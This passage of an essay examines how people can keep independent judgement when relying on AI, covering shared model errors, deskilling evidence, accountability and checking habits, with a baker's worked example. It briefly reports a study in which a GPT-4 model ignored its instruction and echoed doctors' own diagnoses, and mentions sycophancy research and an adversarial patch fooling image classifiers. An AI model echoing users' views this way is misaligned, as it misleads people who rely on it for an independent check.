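Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems and found that all of them missed the same 17. No method of choosing among the models' answers can get those problems right. They make up 5.2% of the total, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

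Users might hope to avoid shared mistakes by getting a second opinion from another company's model. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this helps less than it seems to. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept a given false claim is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

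If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, both will accept the same false claim 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, that rises to 3.7%, so the second model misses 37% of the first one's mistakes instead of 10%.

Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs from 15 models, using simple classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Adding a less similar model helps little if that model makes more mistakes.

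They also describe a way to find some shared mistakes without an answer key. A user can ask both models whether 61 is smaller than 72, and separately whether it is larger. If both models say yes to both questions, they share a mistake. But two models that both have the order backwards will answer consistently, so the check will miss their mistake.

A shared system may still be better than many separate ones. Suppose 100 firms need a contract clause. They could each use their own drafter, who gets it wrong 3% of the time, or all use the same AI-written clause, which has a 1% chance of being wrong. On average, three firms would end up with a faulty clause if they used separate drafters, and one would if they shared the AI's. The shared clause is worse only if 100 simultaneous failures do more than 300 times the damage of one, as they might if the firms all needed the same few lawyers at once.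 A shared mistake is also easier to fix once someone finds it.

### Leaving it to somebody else

When many people rely on the same answer, each has less incentive to check it, so it may go unchecked. Suppose a check costs £30 and would save every user of a shared answer £100 on average, and that users can't see whether anyone else has made it. A lone user would always check. With two users, each has some reason to leave it to the other. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma, and its standard solution is that each user skips the check 30% of the time, so nobody checks in 9% of cases. With 100 users, each skips it nearly 99% of the time, and nobody checks in about 30% of cases.

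Real users don't calculate like this, and the example is based on incentives, not on observations of people using AI. But it fits what happened with biology preprints, where most of the invented references got past both editors and referees.

Some results attract many checkers. Dozens of people compiled the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, partly because it was famous. For other results, institutions assign someone to check. Koskinen quotes the philosopher Sanford Goldberg on the "wide network of people who 'police' our epistemic communities", such as a journal's referees. Assigning the check to one person wastes far less effort than asking every user to do it, and publishing what that person examined lets other users know what remains unchecked.

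### Do people lose the skill?

People who rely on a system may become worse at the task themselves, and then be unable to tell when the system is wrong. The best-known evidence comes from Budzyń and colleagues' study of four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021. From then on, the examination date determined whether doctors worked with the software or without it.

The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found an adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. That is a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

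Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to depend on the software and paid less attention without it. But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking, so they can't rule out that the doctors were more rushed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also cautions against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

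Two other results make the finding harder to interpret. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. Either the software failed to make up for the doctors' loss of skill, or something else was lowering detection both with and without AI. If the doctors really had become worse at working without AI, some randomised trials may overstate its benefit, because they compare assisted doctors with unassisted colleagues whom AI has already made less careful.

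*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence of such a loss. Pedersen and colleagues looked for one by taking the software away. Their experienced doctors found polyps in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this gain disappeared after adjustment. The experienced doctors' result is reassuring but not conclusive, because its margin of error includes a fall to about 23%.

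Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect may wear off. If it does, the cause was probably a lapse of attention and not a lost skill. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection did not decline after AI arrived, though doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a decline. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that training with AI improved trainees' later colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors.

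The evidence that relying on AI does lasting harm to people's skills is weak so far, and all of it concerns spotting growths on a screen. A lawyer's ability to judge an argument may fade faster or more slowly.

Losing a skill matters only if someone will need it. Few people can work out a square root by hand, and hardly anyone minds. But a society that relies on AI diagnoses still needs some doctors who can diagnose without AI, both to take over when the system fails and to provide the answers that others test it against. Lange argues that people lose less expertise if they weigh an AI system's output together with their own reasons, because this keeps them engaged. But under his rule they would defer in most cases, so they would get little practice.

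### Objecting to an answer

Suppose the company behind the baker's chatbot earns a fee whenever a user takes out a mortgage. The chatbot is right 95% of the time, and all its mistakes favour buying. A chatbot that made random mistakes could be just as accurate, so the baker can't detect the bias from the accuracy figure. He or someone acting for him would have to test the advice itself.

He has a similar problem if the bank turns him down because its own AI system rates his street as declining. Saying he disagrees won't change the bank's decision, but the council's records might, if he can find out which claim to challenge. An applicant whom every employer's model has rejected is worse off, because she has nowhere else to apply.

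However, people rarely contest expert opinions without help. A patient goes to a second doctor, and a defendant hires a lawyer. As Hardwig observed, a layperson may not be able to tell whether her objection is any good, and people who test expert claims badly can end up rejecting sound advice. Bias is also easier to see across many cases than in one. Researchers compared drug companies' studies with other studies and noticed that the companies' studies seldom reached unfavourable conclusions. No one could have seen this pattern by reading a single paper.

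So the baker needs access to someone who can test the claims he can't test himself, who doesn't work for the bank or the chatbot's maker, and whose findings the bank has to consider. That expert can tell him whether rents are falling, but he still has to decide for himself how much risk he should be willing to take with his savings.

### The case for checking less

Relying on experts usually works well. Patients and airline passengers trust their lives to work they can't follow, and would do worse by relying on themselves. Crooked Timber (2026) adds that human minds are often opaque to each other too, and suggests weighing the value of a result against the effort of monitoring how a person or system produced it. This is a good argument against making every user a checker, but a weaker one against having checkers at all, because passengers are safe partly thanks to inspectors they never meet.

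Human checking can also make results worse. The dermatologists who rejected 61 correct answers from their AI system would have scored higher by accepting everything it suggested. Adding weaker judges to a panel of models can also lower its accuracy. On one of Kohli's datasets, the nine models scored 77.7% by majority vote, while the best of them scored 84.2% alone.

These results are a reason not to let a weaker checker overrule a stronger source, but disagreement can still help decide what to look into. On one dataset, Kohli's nine judges were right on 90.9% of the items they all agreed on, but their majority answer was right on only 63.1% of those they disagreed on.

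Machines may also become better checkers than people. In the earlier example of a system that is right 95% of the time, a user who was right 70% of the time could find 35 of its 50 errors by looking into all 320 disagreements. If a second model replaced her, also right 95% of the time and with errors as closely correlated with the system's as those of Kohli's judges were with each other, it would disagree with the system on only 58 questions. The system would be wrong on 29 of those, so the second model would find nearly as many errors as the user with less than a fifth of the work. If its errors were independent of the system's, it would find about 48 of the 50.

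A hospital or law firm with a limited budget might therefore reasonably choose the machine. But it would gain far more from finding a checker of either kind that doesn't repeat the system's mistakes.

### Does someone have to answer for the system?

Koskinen thinks reliability is not enough, at least in science. Scientists have to trust their colleagues, but their communities use training, peer review and records that others can examine to limit how much trust is needed. The trust that remains is in people who can be held responsible for what they did.

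Nobody understands an essentially opaque AI system well enough to take full responsibility for it, including for any value judgements built into it. An image classifier that looks for tumours, for example, has to balance missed cancers against false alarms, and it may have learned that balance in training without anyone choosing it.

Koskinen accepts that scientists can learn how reliable an opaque system is by testing it, but thinks this justifies only relying on the system and doesn't give them a person to trust. Tests can also miss strange failures. Researchers designed a small printed patch that made image classifiers label almost any scene containing it as a toaster. Testing the classifiers on ordinary photographs would not have revealed this weakness.

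Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, replies with the example of AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Scientists rely on it even though it is opaque. Ortmann argues that they need compelling evidence that it is reliable for the purpose at hand, gathered properly by trustworthy researchers, but don't need to trust that anyone understands everything the network learned in training. Biologists can get such evidence by measuring a protein's shape in the laboratory and comparing it with the predicted shape, without knowing how the network made the prediction.

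Others defend similar positions. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) agrees with Koskinen that science requires trust between people but denies that it requires full transparency from AI systems. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) argues that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge even though its predictions are untested and nobody knows the principles behind their success.

Ortmann and Koskinen disagree less than it may seem, since both want accountable people. Koskinen wants those people to understand the system, while Ortmann only asks that they have tested it well. Ortmann seems right about AlphaFold2, because a laboratory measurement doesn't share the network's errors. Ortmann's reply is less convincing where nobody can make such a measurement soon, as with the baker's forecast, or where the output depends on a value judgement that no experiment can settle. The reply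 also gives people a reason to keep testing, since showing that a system is reliable for one purpose is weak evidence that it is reliable for the next.

Koskinen allows one exception, when scientists use an opaque system only to come up with an idea and then justify the idea separately. Machine-checked proofs fit this description well.

### Which arguments need people?

| Reason to keep checking | Does the checker have to be independent? | Does it have to be a person? |
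|---|---|---|
| Track records go stale | Yes | No |
| Errors coincide | Yes | No |
| Users leave it to others | Yes | No, but a person or organisation should be responsible for the check |
| Skills decay | No, practice is enough | Yes, though not everyone |
| Users need to contest answers | Yes | Partly: a machine can test the facts, but people decide what to object to and which risks to accept |

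People might still be the best check on errors that models share, if human mistakes differ more from a model's than another model's mistakes do. Kohli estimates that ten human judges are worth four to six independent ones, about twice the figure for the nine models. But the study treated the most common answer among 100 people as correct, so a mistake that most of them made would have counted as the right answer. It also measured how closely people's errors match each other's, while a user choosing a checker needs to know how closely they match the AI system's.

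Using different evidence often makes a check more independent than using a different kind of mind. A second chatbot and a human adviser could make the same mistake about the baker's street if both start from the estate agents' regional table. Either could correct it by checking the council's survey.

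## Which habits preserve independent judgement, and do they work?

The baker can visit the council to check one claim, but he can't do that for all sixty of his citations. A few habits could help him choose what to check and keep him from leaving all his thinking to the chatbot. Researchers have tested some of these habits in experiments, while the case for others rests mostly on arithmetic or common sense.

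### Answering before you look

One of the best-tested habits is to write down an answer, with a reason, before looking at the AI's. Disagreement with the AI helps a user find its errors, but only if she formed her opinion independently.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested which one to remove, and was wrong on a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing functions", the researchers' term for designs meant to make people think first: they answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it.

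When the AI was wrong, people shown its suggestion from the start followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the forcing designs. The forcing designs raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI got 49% right on the same meals. Across all the meals, the forcing designs made almost no difference (57% right, compared with 56%). People using them must therefore have done slightly worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67% instead of 72%. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that answering first works better than waiting. People also tended to dislike the designs that did most to stop them following wrong suggestions.

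*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested the effect of answering before seeing AI advice, using 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. They read about classroom situations and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One situation involved a student who rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice treated the student's silence as a lack of engagement.

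On the half of the questions where the advice was misleading, trainees who answered before seeing it were right 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw it first. When the advice was good, those who answered first were right 65.2% of the time and the others 66.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If that one-point loss is real, answering first improves overall accuracy when the AI is wrong on more than about 6% of questions.

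Answering before consulting the AI did not clearly help doctors in another trial. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US doctors written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who answered first scored 82%, and those who consulted the AI first scored 85%, which was not a significant difference. However, the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about 9 points. GPT-4 alone scored about as well as either group, so the doctors had relatively few errors to catch, which may explain why answering first did not help.

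The doctors who answered first also pasted their answers into the chat. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's views, but it doesn't seem to have done so. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of a doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the chat included them and 3% when it didn't. This is a reason for users to withhold their answer until the AI has given its own. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) includes a prompt asking the model to rank possible diagnoses before the doctor shares hers. Leaving her answer out of the chat is safer, because it doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

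#### Ten minutes or thirty

Answering before consulting an AI takes time. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) asked 393 people to act as city councillors and decide whether to accept a company's offer over water it had contaminated. They had seven documents of varying quality and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay. The essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about which documents to trust.

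| Average essay score | Chatbot for the first third | Chatbot throughout | Chatbot for the last third | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 30 minutes | 4.5 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

People given 10 minutes did better if they had the chatbot from the start, while those given 30 minutes tended to do better if they started alone. This reversal was statistically significant, although none of the differences in performance among the 30-minute groups was. Among people given 30 minutes, those who used the chatbot only at the end also gave more balanced arguments than those who never had it. So starting alone is probably better for someone with half an hour, but using the AI from the start may be better for someone with ten minutes.

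Asking people to reflect on an answer they have already seen seems to help less. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written drafts, some with planted errors. People who had to name an assumption behind the AI's plan judged the drafts more accurately than those who had to say what would happen if a key step failed, but neither group was clearly more accurate than people who just clicked "Proceed". *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment on assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing methods did not reduce bias from AI recommendations.

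### Looking outside the page

Professional fact-checkers immediately leave an unfamiliar website and look it up elsewhere, according to Maryland Today. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites. The historians and students were often misled by features that are easy to manipulate. Digital Promise reports that the fact-checkers were the fastest and most accurate, and that Wineburg and McGrew concluded that reading a source closely before checking it wastes a great deal of time.

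Lateral reading works because the owner of a website controls its content but not what other people say about it. The comparison included only ten fact-checkers, who may have had other advantages over the historians. Better evidence that the habit itself helps comes from teaching it. *Lateral reading* (2021), a later paper with nearly the same title, reports that school and college students had become better at evaluating online content after in-person lessons in fact-checkers' methods, and tests an online version for college students.

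These studies were about websites, but the same reasoning applies to a chatbot. If the baker asks the chatbot whether the estate agents are trustworthy, he is still relying on it. He could instead spend ten minutes searching for the firm's name and find out that it earns commission on sales. If three websites repeat the firm's press release, he should count them as one source.

### Checking by another route

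A user who rereads an argument tends to repeat its mistakes. They can instead see whether a different method gives the same answer, or work out what else would be true if the answer were right and check that.

Suppose the chatbot says that rents on the baker's street have risen by 4% a year for ten years, which would make them about 48% higher (1.04¹⁰ ≈ 1.48). His neighbour signed a lease ten years ago at £15,000, and her landlord has just raised the rent to £16,500, an increase of 10%, or about 1% a year. One lease can't establish what happened on the whole street, but a single conversation with his neighbour has given the baker a good reason to doubt the 4%.

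If her rent had risen by 48%, the claim would have passed the test but could still have been false. Such a test is most useful when a false claim would probably fail it.

A claim that implies something false must be wrong, and no experiment is needed to prove this. But Shaw and Nave's puzzles showed that people don't always make the effort to check.

### Asking for answers that are cheap to check

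Users can also ask for answers in a form that is easier to check, such as a spreadsheet with live formulas instead of a paragraph about cash flow, or a quotation with a page number instead of a link to an 80-page report.

*AI Watchdog* summarises five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. It also cites work in which users were better at verifying a data analysis when it was split into steps and assumptions they could edit. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on AI answers, while sources helped them reject wrong ones.

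More detail doesn't always make checking easier. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* compared four ways of presenting AI advice. People followed 67.8% of the correct advice with the first and 77.4% with the fourth, but the share of wrong advice they followed rose almost as much, from 56.2% to 64.6%. They agreed with the AI more often without getting better at telling when it was right.

Asking for a different form costs little, but a model can still choose a misleading quotation or leave out contrary evidence.

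### Asking a second model

Asking a second model is a tempting check because it takes only a minute. The user should ask the original question in a new chat, without the first model's answer, because Everett and colleagues' results suggest that a model that sees someone else's answer may stop being independent of it.

Because models often share errors, agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it seems. If two equally accurate models give different answers to a yes/no question, neither answer is more likely to be right. The user has to settle the question some other way, but she at least knows that it needs checking.

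A second model can be more useful if the user gives it a different task, such as searching for evidence against the first answer. This search may find a document that the first model didn't have. The user still has to read the document, which takes much longer than asking for it.

### Checking a random sample

Someone who can't check everything can estimate how many items are bad by checking a few at random. If a share *p* of the items are bad and she checks *n* of them, the chance that she finds at least one bad item is

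$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If 5% of items are bad, checking 20 at random gives a 64% chance of finding at least one bad item (1 − 0.95²⁰). Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 checks.

| Share of items that are bad | Chance that 20 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 20% | 99% | 14 |

The table's figures are calculated for a large batch and a checker who never misses an error. A checker who notices only 80% of errors, like the contract firm's clerk, has a 56% chance of finding at least one in 20 checks if the error rate is 5%.

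A sample with no errors puts a rough limit on the error rate. If 59 checks find no errors, the rate is probably below 5%, because at any higher rate that many checks would all come back clean less than one time in twenty. By the same reasoning, 20 clean checks only rule out rates above about 14%.

But checking a sample doesn't show whether any particular unchecked item is right. In a batch of 1,000 items with 50 bad ones, 59 checks will find about three on average and leave the other 47. That may be acceptable if each error does a little harm, but not if one item could cause a disaster, because a random sample will probably miss it. The user should check all the high-stakes items first, then draw the sample from the rest.

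She should also let a random number generator choose the sample. Checking whatever looks suspicious is a good way to find errors, but it will make the whole batch look worse than it is, while checking whatever is easiest will usually make the batch look better than it is.

### Writing down what you checked

A user can keep a record of each important claim, noting whether and how she checked it, and whether she is relying on someone else's check or taking it on trust. If a source later turns out to be wrong, she can use the record to see which conclusions to revisit. Another person can use it to continue her checking.

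People are poor judges of how careful they have been. In Zhi and colleagues' experiment, essay quality varied between the groups, but participants' ratings of their own critical thinking were nearly the same. A written list is harder to misremember than a feeling of having been thorough.

There is little direct evidence for this habit. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* proposes that clinicians record their own judgement and the model's separately before telling the model a possible diagnosis, but offers this as a hypothesis for others to test. The habit takes perhaps a minute per claim. The main danger is that people start writing "checked" next to claims they only glanced at, so the record should include what they looked at.

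### Practising without the system

People can also do some of their work without AI, for example by handling every tenth contract themselves. This keeps their skills in use and lets them find out how often they are right without AI.

So far, there is only weak evidence that people lose skills by relying on AI, or that practice prevents this. Among Zhi and colleagues' participants given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout could summarise about two of the seven documents afterwards, compared with three for those who never had it. That suggests they learned less about the case, but not that they lost any ability. Yan retested the trainee teachers without AI two weeks later. Those who had answered before seeing the advice scored 47.2%, those who had seen the advice first scored 40.8%, and those who had never had AI scored 45.2%. These differences could be due to chance.

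Some experience may not offer much protection against an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which moderately experienced radiologists rated only 24.8% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, barely better than beginners.

Working alone also means making more mistakes. A user who is right 70% of the time and gives up a system that is right 95% of the time will make 25 more errors per 100 questions. She can avoid most of these extra errors and still get practice by answering each question herself first, then consulting the system before she acts.

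### Forty citations in eight hours

The baker has a week to decide whether to make an offer on the building. He sets aside eight hours, and £600 for a statistician in case he needs her.

He has already seen the chatbot's advice to buy, so he can no longer answer that question independently. But he can still decide what would change his mind. He pays £18,000 a year in rent, and owning the building would cost £21,000 a year. He decides to buy only if his rent would otherwise reach £21,000 within ten years, which would take increases of about 1.6% a year.

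Next he asks the chatbot for a shorter report that gives a page number and an exact quotation for every citation. The new version has 40 citations. He marks six that could reverse his decision if they were wrong, including the one for the 4% rent increase.

| Step | Minutes | What he finds |
|---|---|---|
| Write down what would change his mind | 20 | Rents must rise by at least 1.6% a year |
| Get a shorter report and mark the decisive citations | 20 | 40 citations, of which six are decisive |
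| Confirm that all 40 sources exist | 40 | They do |
| Read the six decisive passages and look up who published them | 90 | The 4% is an average of asking rents across the region, from a firm that earns commission on sales |
| Read 12 of the other 34, chosen at random | 60 | Two don't support the sentences that cite them |
| Redo the cash flow with slower rent growth | 60 | At 1% a year, his rent takes 16 years to reach £21,000, instead of four |
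| Ask a second model for evidence against buying | 30 | Council minutes mention a survey of rents on side streets |
| Read the survey at the planning office | 90 | Rents on streets like his have been falling |
| Write up the record | 30 | He has checked 18 citations and is taking 22 on trust |

This takes seven hours and 20 minutes. If he had read 12 of the 40 citations at random, he would have had only a 30% chance of picking the one for the rent increase.

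Two bad citations in a sample of 12 suggest that about four of the 22 he didn't read are also bad, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from none to twelve. He doesn't know which ones. This is acceptable because none of the 22 would change his decision, but he shouldn't repeat any of them to his bank as fact.

After about three hours, he knew that the report gave him no good reason to expect 4% rent growth. That alone didn't mean rents were flat. The survey and his neighbour's lease were evidence about his own street or ones like it, and both pointed to growth below 1.6%. He decided not to buy at the asking price.

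He also keeps the £600, because he no longer needs to know whether the projections handle a wrong figure correctly. If the 4% had held up, he should have hired the statistician next, because he can't judge the method behind the projections himself.

### What groups can do

Some habits only work if other people take part. One is publishing results in a form that outsiders can recheck, as Alpöge did with the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

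Researchers with less famous results have started doing the same. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) reports that more than a dozen people in Taylor's research community have verified papers in Lean, with AI writing the code. A colleague maintains a shared library of the field's basic theory, so authors don't each have to write and defend their own definitions. Taylor thinks he was probably the worst student in his Lean course, but about ten hours of classes taught him enough to check later that the code stated his results correctly. Authors also need a subscription to a leading AI model and someone to maintain the library.

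Groups can also assign each check to a named person. In the earlier volunteer's dilemma with 100 users, nobody checked the answer about 30% of the time. If one person has the job and does it 95% of the time, the answer goes unchecked 5% of the time. She is more likely to do it well if she is paid or credited for it, as Tao proposes for mathematicians who referee and explain proofs. Her name should appear next to a description of what she examined, because "checked by a mathematician" could mean she read the statement, ran the code or worked through the proof.

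A group can test its checkers by planting errors, which a person checking alone can't do. If the contract firm hides 20 mistakes in its drafts and the clerk finds 16, she catches about 80%. If she also finds 12 real mistakes, there were probably about 15, so she missed about three. This works only if the planted mistakes are as hard to spot as real ones, and someone has to remove any planted mistakes she misses before the contracts go out. *The extended hollowed mind* proposes a similar measure for research on AI users, along with measures of how long they spend checking and the quality of the evidence they look for.

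Finally, colleagues can make sure that people answer before they see the AI's answer. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025) argues that experts who assess people for the courts need structured safeguards against bias, because being aware of it isn't enough. One approach it recommends, linear sequential unmasking, controls the order in which an expert sees information, so that she assesses the evidence before seeing anything that might sway her. A hospital could similarly release an AI system's diagnosis only after the doctor has entered her own. Given Everett and colleagues' results, the hospital should test this on its own cases before making it a rule, since the delay may not be worth it if the system is rarely wrong.
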